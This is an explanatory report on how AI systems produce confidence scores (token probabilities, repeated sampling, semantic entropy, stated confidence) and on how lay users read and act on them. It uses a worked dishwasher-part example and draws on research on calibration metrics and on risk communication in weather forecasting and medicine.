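# How lay users read AI confidence displays and act on them

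## What is an AI confidence display, and what would it mean to use one well?

An AI confidence display is anything on a screen that shows a user how likely an AI system's answer is to be correct. It is based on a confidence score, a number attached to one answer. The score can come from the model's own stated estimate, from the probabilities of the words in the answer, or from how often repeated attempts agree. Designers present the score in a form such as a percentage, a phrase, a colour or highlighted words. They hope users will act on the answers that are likely to be correct and check the rest. Lay users, people with no special training in statistics, AI or the subject of the decision, have the most to gain because they often have no other way to judge an answer.

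Many lay users already act on AI answers with money at stake. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), the data analytics company JD Power surveyed 4,000 people about their finances and found that 40% had used AI to help manage them in the previous three months. PBS News' *Take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That figure is rough because it relies on self-reports and because Pearl.com, which ran the survey, is a professional services platform with a likely interest in the result. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, a version of the PBS News article, opens with an invented retiree, Suzy, who asks a chatbot when to claim Social Security. She gets a calm, well-organized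 answer and never calls a financial planner, though the answer may have ignored her younger spouse's poor health. Suzy had no confidence display to consult, only the chatbot's assured tone, which a language model can produce as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

A smaller decision is easier to work through. Someone's dishwasher has a broken pump, and a chatbot answers that a certain part, which the shop won't take back, fits the machine. The confidence score for that answer is 85%. The buyer might see it in any of these forms:

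- a percentage beside the answer: "85% confident";
- a phrase: "I'm fairly sure this part fits";
- a colour: a green dot, or an amber one if the designer has set a stricter limit for green;
- a highlighted word: shading on the part number, as the piece of the answer most likely to be wrong.

Of the four displays, only the percentage shows the score as a number. The phrase and the dot would probably look the same at 82% or 88%, and the shading needs a separate score for each piece of the answer. With any of them, the buyer still has to decide how far to believe the score and what to do about it.

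### Calibration and discrimination

Good confidence scores have both calibration and discrimination, but scores can have either one without the other. Scores are calibrated when they match the share of answers that are correct, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the scores' average level.

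Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets seven right. Here are three invented sets of scores for those same ten answers.

| Answer | Outcome | Flat scores | Two-level scores | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 40% | 95% |
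| 7 | right | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 90% |

The flat scores are perfectly calibrated, since every answer carries 70% and 70% of the answers are right, but they are useless for picking out the wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use this case to show that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. A buyer who sees 70% beside the dishwasher answer learns how often the system is right overall, and would have seen the same 70% beside any of the three wrong answers. Calibration over all questions also doesn't guarantee calibration over questions about dishwasher parts.

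The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

We sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by their stated confidence. For each bin $B_m$, we find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. We then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A score of zero is perfect. The system is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

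The flat scores have an ECE of 0. So do the two-level scores, because all five answers at 100% are right and two of the five at 40% are. The inflated scores differ from accuracy by 5 points on seven answers and 90 points on three, which gives an ECE of 0.305. An analyst who put all ten answers into a single bin from 90% to 100% would compare an average confidence of 93.5% with an accuracy of 70% and get 0.235 instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the result depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify.

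For discrimination the common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, written AUC or AUROC. The name comes from a graph, but there is a simpler way to define it. If $s^{+}$ is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and $s^{-}$ the score of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUC as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer and bet that the right one has the higher score. AUC is how often you win, with a tie counting as half a win. A coin flip gives 0.5. The table has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. With the flat scores, all 21 are ties, so the AUC is 0.5. With the two-level scores, you win 15 bets and tie 6, for an AUC of 0.86. With the inflated scores, you win every bet, for a perfect AUC of 1, even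 though every answer scored at 90% is wrong.

Researchers disagree about which property deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUC harder to interpret and less useful once people are using a system, because it doesn't measure what the confidence numbers mean. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluations to put discrimination first. They reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated system that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the system would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them, and the share falls below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or higher.

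Some of the results behind that range come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.778 and clear overconfidence for GPT-3.5, an even older model, on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The safest practice is probably to report ECE and AUC together with the Brier score, as *CALIBER* (2026) does. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It penalizes both faults, and is 0.21 for the flat scores above, 0.12 for the two-level scores and 0.24 for the inflated ones.

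### When a score should lead to a check

Back to the buyer and the 85%. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is correct. The buyer can check it, say by phoning the manufacturer, at a cost $c$ in time and trouble, and assume for now that the check always reveals the truth. Acting on a wrong answer costs $L$. Someone who accepts the answer without checking faces an expected loss of $(1-p)\times L$, so checking is worth it when

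$$(1-p)\times L > c$$

If the phone call costs 10 and the part costs 200, the expected loss from accepting is 0.15 × 200 = 30, so the buyer should call. If the part costs 50, the expected loss is only 7.5, so the buyer should order it without calling, even though the answer and its score are the same. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest score at which accepting makes sense, $1-c/L$, which is 95% for the expensive part and 80% for the cheap one. So no percentage is high enough to act on in general, and a designer who picks one cut-off for all users, as a colour display requires, is guessing what they have at stake.

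The rule also helps with the disagreement over calibration and discrimination. Take the ten answers in the table, with $c = 10$ and $L = 50$, and a user who takes every score at face value:

- With flat scores the expected loss is 15 on every answer, so the user checks all ten and pays 100.
- With two-level scores the user accepts the five answers at 100%, checks the five at 40%, and pays 50.
- With inflated scores the expected loss never exceeds 5, so the user accepts everything and loses 150 on the three wrong answers.

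The inflated scores had perfect discrimination but did the most damage. A user who knew that 90% from this system meant "wrong" could have checked just those three answers and paid 30. Learning that takes a record of past answers and outcomes, which an engineer has but someone asking about a dishwasher for the first time does not. Discrimination therefore limits how much a score can save, while calibration determines whether a lay user gets that saving by taking the number at face value. Each of the two systems that failed here did so because it lacked one of these properties.

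Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) generalize this rule in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* In their model, the user either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task alone, possibly incorrectly. If $a$ is the chance that the user's own attempt succeeds, the lowest acceptable score becomes, in the notation used here, $a-c/L$. With $a = 1$, this is the rule above. If the buyer reads the parts diagram instead of phoning, and reads it correctly only 90% of the time, the limit for the part that costs 200 falls from 95% to 85%. An answer with a score of 85%, which clearly called for a check before, is now equally worth accepting or checking. This matters for lay users, whose own checks are often poor. Bansal and colleagues also assume that users are rational and take the score as accurate, both of which are doubtful for real people.

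Checking can also be a matter of degree. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI draft for an error and becomes more likely to find it the longer the search goes on. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an existing error, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with the consequences of missing it. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above roughly 0.85%. His formula gives about 14 minutes of checking for a draft with a 15% chance of error, and about 3 for one with a 1.5% chance. If the true rate is 9%, a worker who believes it is ten times lower loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including time spent on the consequences of missed errors, while a worker who believes it is ten times higher loses about 7. An overconfident score is therefore worse than an equally underconfident one, at least where errors have serious consequences.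 The model describes an ideal worker, and Lijo tested it only on AI reviewers.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to stakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 114 people solve hard mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Each participant earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. They accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher. The participants saw no confidence scores, so the experiment supports the part of the rule about stakes but doesn't test the part about confidence.

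### How researchers measure what users do

In most experiments on AI advice, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer (with its confidence display, if the researchers are testing one), and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance, of which 20 used a sequence of this kind and 20 recruited novices. When a participant's final answer matches the AI's, the first answer shows researchers whether the advice changed anything or the two already agreed. But it also makes the experiment less like ordinary life, since few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so may well make them harder to sway.

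These experiments can measure trust, reliance and the accuracy of the final decision. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is behaviour, specifically whether the participant follows the advice. The three can change independently. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

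People's confidence in their own decisions is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged 40 claims before and after reading AI advice written in several rhetorical styles. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't improve their accuracy. Similarly, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy to 49.8%, but a further explanation from the AI made them more confident without making them more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. At that rate, they would have been much more accurate if they had always copied its answer.

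Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. For example, a participant's first answer might differ from the AI's on 100 yes-or-no questions, with the AI right on 70 and the participant right on 30.

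| What the participant does | Advice followed | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70 answers at random | 70% | 21 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 58% |
| Follows all 100 | 100% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70% |
| Follows exactly the 70 correct ones | 70% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100% |

A display that moved people from the first row to the second would raise their accuracy by 12 points. An experimenter who looked only at final accuracy might call that a success, but people would be no better at telling good answers from bad ones, and they would now accept every error the AI made. The first and third rows have the same level of reliance and differ only in which advice the participant follows. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall in people's decisions along these lines, into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it on the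 wrong occasions. They compare participants with a rational person who has the same information, which is a fairer standard than the third row because no real confidence score identifies every error.

Researchers differ in what they count as overreliance. Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use an approach that includes cases where the participant's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are all wrong. Ten others use measures that exclude such cases because the AI did not cause the error. Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that counting right and wrong outcomes ignores what the person could have known at the time. The buyer of the part that costs 50 made a good decision by accepting an answer at 85% confidence. About 15 times in 100, that decision will lead to the wrong part, and an experimenter counting outcomes will record each of those cases as overreliance.

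## How does an AI system arrive at a confidence figure?

In the dishwasher example, the buyer's 85% was an assumption. A real score depends on the method the engineers chose, and different methods can give very different scores for the same answer.

Suppose the chatbot replies with only a part number, DP-740. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In this example, it writes the tokens "DP", "-7" and "40", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. The engineers then ask it the same question ten times. Seven replies name the DP-740, two the DP-710 and one the DP-470. Finally, they ask the model how confident it is, and it writes "95%".

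| Score | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | Product of the three token probabilities | How likely the model is to write exactly this wording |
| 88% | Geometric mean of the three | The typical probability of one token |
| 70% | Seven matching replies out of ten | How stable the answer is across repeats of the question |
| 95% | The model's own statement | What the model has learned to write when someone asks how sure it is |

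None of these scores is by definition the probability that the DP-740 fits the machine. One might come close, but engineers can only find out by comparing scores with outcomes over many questions. The choice of method also affects what the buyer does. With the costs used earlier, the cheaper part was worth ordering without a phone call at 80% or above, so the buyer would call first if shown either of the two lower scores.

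### Token probabilities

The 68% is the probability of the whole sequence of tokens. If $x$ is the text before the answer and $s_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token, then

$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

which here is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684. This costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute these probabilities anyway in order to write. But each extra token multiplies the result by a number below one, so long answers get low scores. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, scores 0.36 even though no part of it was in much doubt.

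The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to taking their geometric mean:

$$\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\Bigr)$$

The part number now scores 0.88 and the long sentence 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this length normalization has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it. The normalized score is no longer the probability of any event, and it can hide a low-probability token. A sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.50 scores 0.96, even if the 0.50 token is the digits of the part number, the only token the buyer cares about.

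Both scores also combine doubt about the answer with doubt about how to phrase it. A model may assign all its probability to Paris as the capital of France but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each wording gets a low score.

A score based on token probabilities also depends on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities in different contexts. In one, the answer followed the bare question. In another, it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average score rose from 0.15 in the first context to 0.73 in the second. AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the ranking of the answers changed as well as the level. The models' stated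 confidence had an AUC of 0.70, so an engineer could conclude that token probabilities are worse or better than the model's own statements, depending on a technical choice that users would not see. The token scores were overconfident for every model on every set of questions when computed with the original prompt, which seems the natural context to use.

Engineers can get around the wording problem by showing the model its answer, asking whether it is (a) true or (b) false, and reading off the probability of the token "a". Researchers call this P(True). It takes a second call to the model, and more if the engineers first collect alternative answers to show alongside, as Farquhar and colleagues did. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about tables, P(True) improved discrimination for other models but made it much worse for Gemini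 2.5 Flash. That model's AUC was 0.81 with stated confidence and 0.51, about as good as flipping a coin, with P(True).

All of this requires access to the probabilities, and the leading providers have largely withdrawn it:

- **OpenAI.** According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only with the model's reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.
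- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that field empty.
- **Google.** The company added the feature to its Gemini service for developers in July 2025, as Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced. More recently a developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported on Google's developer forum that it still worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the two newer models. The reply was that this is intended and that 3.X models no longer return the probabilities. A forum reply is thinner evidence than documentation, though it fits what the developer saw.

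Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read every probability it computes, but a company that builds a consumer product on a leading closed model often has only the model's text.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Sampled-consistency confidence needs nothing but text. A model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. If $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the answers to $K$ repeats and $\hat a$ is the most common one, the majority share is

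$$\mathrm{SC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

For the DP-740, the share is 7/10, a rough estimate because there are so few samples. If a model names the DP-740 exactly 70% of the time, about 92% of batches of ten will contain between five and nine matching replies. The buyer could therefore see anything from 50% to 90% without any change in the model.

Counting matches is easy with bare part numbers. With full sentences, software has to recognize that "The DP-740 fits" and "You need a DP-740" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues put two replies in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and they use another language model to judge that. They then compute the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the replies spread over different meanings:

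$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

Here $c$ is a group of replies with the same meaning, and $P(c\mid x)$ is the combined probability of the wordings in it. Without access to token probabilities, engineers can use each group's share of the replies instead, which performed about as well. For the dishwasher part the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.80$$

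in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten replies agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be 2.30. Unlike the majority share, it also depends on how the minority replies spread out. Had the three dissenting replies all named the same part, the entropy would be 0.61. Had they named three different parts, it would be 0.94. The majority share is 70% in every case. The drawback for a display is that 0.80 nats means nothing to a lay user, and a designer who wants a percentage has to work out a conversion from a record of past answers and outcomes.

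Grouping can also fail. One of Farquhar and colleagues' test questions asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave the year and others the full date, and the software counted this as disagreement. Scoring a whole paragraph takes more work. For short biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This gives each claim its own score, which a designer needs to highlight the doubtful ones, but it requires many more calls to the model.

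Sampling is expensive because ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, especially with reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per call, so ten samples take ten calls.

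A worse problem for the buyer is that a model can be consistently wrong. If the chatbot learned an incorrect part number from an old catalogue, all ten replies may repeat it, giving a score of 100%. Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary and change with the random seed. For example, when they asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. Sampling exposes that kind of error, but not one the model repeats every time.

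Semantic entropy did well when tested against all kinds of error. Over 30 combinations of task and model, it had a mean AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for the same entropy calculation without grouping answers by meaning. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now several generations old. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

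### The model's own statement

Verbalized confidence is the easiest score to get for a developer who can't see token probabilities. It takes one more line in the prompt, such as "report your confidence in this answer", and a few more tokens of output. The model produces the number as it does the rest of its text, by writing tokens that its training has made likely in that position. The number may well partly reflect how reliable the answer is, but nothing in the process guarantees that.

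In older models, stated confidence could change without a similar change in accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to take on various personas. The models stated higher confidence as an expert and lower confidence as a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers got better figures by asking the model in one prompt how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and having it answer them in another. For GPT-4o, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.23 with the ordinary prompt to 0.13, averaged over their nine sets of science questions. However, the estimate covers a batch of ten questions, so it is of limited use to someone who has a single question about a broken dishwasher.

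Stated confidence also tends to bunch near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after they had searched for answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all of its answers at 90 or above. In the test's "clean" condition, the answers in that band averaged 98.5% confidence but were only 82.9% accurate. In a second condition, with the evidence buried, the model scored only five answers below 90, and four of them were wrong. A low score was therefore a useful warning, but about 22 of the 118 answers at 90 or above were also wrong, and their scores would not have alerted a user.

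The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was far better calibrated when judging whether portraits were AI-generated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick by 29 points, but the leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated or slightly underconfident. This is progress, though GPT-5.6 Sol's two results show how much calibration can vary with the task.

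*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, also found mixed results. It put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some with practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Five of the models had a worse Brier score than the 0.19 that a system would get by guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.37, with nearly all its stated probabilities either close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer who took the test, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. A tie to three decimal places is weak evidence for that, particularly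 since the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The five models that did worse than guessing are better evidence that an able model can have poor confidence scores.

Developers can also train a model to express doubt. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do this with the model's own repeated answers:

1. They sample ten answers to each of several thousand questions.
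2. For each answer, they measure how often the other samples don't contradict it.
3. They convert that share into a phrase. Between 55% and 70% becomes "likely", for example, and above 90% becomes "certain".
4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the rewritten answers.

The training takes hours, but afterwards the model needs only one reply to convey roughly what ten samples would have shown. The DP-740 would come with the word "likely". On a scale where 0.5 means that wording and consistency are unrelated and 1 means that they match perfectly, the three trained models rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. In the one model with detailed accuracy results, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points depending on the questions. The replies can sound odd. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was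 unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director. That still gives the reader a clear warning, whereas the untrained model had simply named a director. But because the method teaches a model to report its own consistency, it misses the same errors as sampling, and a misconception that the model repeats every time will be labelled "certain".

Developers can instead train a model for calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a method called CalibSFT to reasoning models. In one version of the test, the model answered each question several times, and its confidence score was the average confidence stated in the replies that gave the majority answer. Training cut the score's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in the training data, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. An average gap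 of 18 points between confidence and accuracy is still large for a percentage that someone is supposed to act on, and lay users are likely to ask many unfamiliar questions.

The same work also combines stated confidence with token probabilities. A model that writes "0.9" may have come close to writing "0.5", and engineers with access to the probabilities of the digits can use them to compute a weighted average. The method counts each digit as the midpoint of its range, so 9 stands for 0.95 and 5 for 0.55. If the digit 9 had a probability of 0.6 and the digit 5 had 0.4, the score would be 0.79 instead of 0.9. This spreads out scores that would otherwise bunch at the top.

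### Comparing the methods

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a good theoretical reason to expect sampled consistency to be calibrated, at least in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to act as assistants. If a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, the model could predict its training text better by shifting some probability to other answers. Training tends to make easy improvements like this. The argument holds only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer.

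Their experiments agreed with the theory. When answers were grouped by meaning, the majority share was well calibrated for base models that replied in a word or a sentence. It was no longer reliably calibrated after reinforcement learning had turned the models into assistants. The same was true when models reasoned step by step, because the answer then depends on working they haven't yet written. The chatbots that lay users meet have usually had the extra training, and many reason before they answer.

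Even with the calibration that the theory predicts, a designer would still have to withhold many correct answers to keep the error rate low. In their review, Yona and colleagues cite a mean AUC of 0.79 for semantic entropy as one of the better results for factual questions. Their simulated system, modelled on a calibration chart from Nakkiran and colleagues' base models, had to withhold over half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

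Del and colleagues made the most direct comparison for reasoning models, testing three open models on 17 tasks. They measured stated confidence, the share of sampled replies that gave the majority answer, and a simple average of the two. When they sampled several replies, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer. The table shows AUC.

| Score | Replies sampled | Mathematics | Science subjects | Humanities |
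|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Majority share | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Majority share | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

A single stated number did about as well as the majority share of two replies, or better, partly because two replies can only agree or disagree, which gives the share just two possible values. Averaging the two scores worked better with two replies than either score alone did with eight. For a developer without token probabilities, asking twice and combining the scores looks like the most efficient option. The average for the DP-740 would be 82.5% if all seven matching replies stated 95%. Del and colleagues chose AUC because they didn't trust either scale as a probability, so their results don't show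 whether answers scored at 82.5% are right 82.5% of the time. Performance also varied by subject. On law questions, which many lay users might well ask, a single stated number had an AUC of 0.57 and the best combination reached only 0.68.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, looked inside the reasoning itself. They scored individual steps in three ways: from token probabilities, from sampled continuations, and from a combination of token probabilities with the model's internal states. One of their models, QwQ-32B, got 87% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems right but only 11% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its average confidence fell much less than that:

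- from 0.80 to 0.61 by token probabilities;
- from 0.79 to 0.70 by sampling;
- from 0.89 to 0.82 by the score that draws on internal states.

These figures measure confidence in individual steps rather than in the final answer, so they needn't match accuracy. Still, a user who saw 0.82 beside the expert questions would have had little warning that about nine in ten answers were wrong. The three scores also differed substantially for the same pieces of reasoning, and Gani and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from any one score alone.

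Yona and colleagues suspect that models will never separate their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly, and propose the more modest goal of matching a model's wording to its internal uncertainty. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, whether or not that answer is right. Eikema and colleagues train models toward the same goal. It is probably achievable, and would make a model's wording more informative. But the buyer wants to know whether the pump will fit, and could easily take "I am confident" as an answer to that question.

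## What do people take a confidence percentage to mean?

Whichever method produced the 85%, the dishwasher buyer sees only the number. To use it, the buyer has to know what it is a percentage of and whether it is high enough. Researchers studied both problems in weather forecasting and medicine long before chatbots. They found that people often incorrectly explain what a percentage means, but in some settings still make better decisions with one than without.

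### A percentage of what?

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. They offered three readings:

- it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region;
- it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time;
- it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but only a fifth to a third of the people in the European cities did. The Europeans most often thought the forecast meant that it would rain for 30% of the time, and they most often named the correct reading as the least appropriate of the three readings. One person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd." When asked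 to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain.

Someone who takes a "30% chance of rain" tomorrow to mean 30% of the time or 30% of the region believes that it will certainly rain, and is unsure only for how long or where. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases over which a percentage is counted. Tomorrow is a single day, so people who hear "30%" have to supply their own set. They also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five out of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

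For a confidence score, the reference class is all the answers that receive the same score, and the buyer sees only one of them. The event that the percentage refers to can also be unclear. In a 1980 study, Murphy and colleagues concluded that students were unsure whether a forecast meant rain at one point or anywhere in the area. Gigerenzer and colleagues disagree with that diagnosis, but with an AI answer, both the reference class and the event could be unclear. If the chatbot gives a part number, a price and fitting instructions, an 85% chance of being "correct" could apply to the part number alone or to the whole reply.

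The European results may make people look more confused than they are. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) attributes part of the confusion to the phrase "days like tomorrow", which 92 Americans rated as the hardest of five readings to understand and imagine. The researchers replaced it with wording about the "ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", since forecasters run many simulations and count how many produce rain. Of the participants who picked one of the readings offered, 67% picked the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier study that used the old wording with similar people. On another question, 73% recognized that the forecast left open whether it would rain at all, which is probably what matters most for a decision. About a quarter still thought that rain was certain. The 114 participants were online workers with more education than the average American, so the general public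 may do worse.

Misreading the forecast also made little difference to what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose the correct reading of the forecast, 54% among those who chose the time reading and 51% among those who chose the region reading. People can apparently learn to treat a percentage as a rough signal without being able to define it, which works as long as the different readings lead to similar actions.

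Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class every time. For the dishwasher, the display could add, "Of every 100 answers we mark 85%, about 85 turn out to be right." This would be easy to add, though the developer would first have to check that it was true. It may not help much, however. *Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that earlier attempts to clarify rain forecasts with new formats and explanations brought slight improvements at best. People can even learn the wrong reading from a careless explanation. For example, the Dutch weather institute's website described a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", which is the region reading.

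### Is 85% high?

Someone who knows what a percentage refers to may still not know whether to worry about it. Hill, Spink and colleagues (2010), in *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention*, held separate focus groups with 19 Australian health consumers and 18 general practitioners. They showed both groups sixteen presentations of the same figure, a 55-year-old woman's 16% risk of a heart attack or stroke within five years. Australian guidelines class 15% or more as high risk. Most of the consumers, including one who said "I don't have to worry; it's only 16%," thought that 16% on its own was safe because it wasn't 75% or 80%.

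The consumers became concerned when the display included something to compare the risk with. One version added that the average risk for someone of the same age and sex was 8%. Another equated the woman's risk with that of an average 67-year-old, and another marked it in the red zone of a thermometer. The consumers' favourite was a bar chart that put the risk next to the average and to the risk with treatment. It got 12 votes, while the percentage alone got three. Only half the consumers understood from displays of smiling green faces and sad red ones that the risk was raised, and some identified with the green faces.

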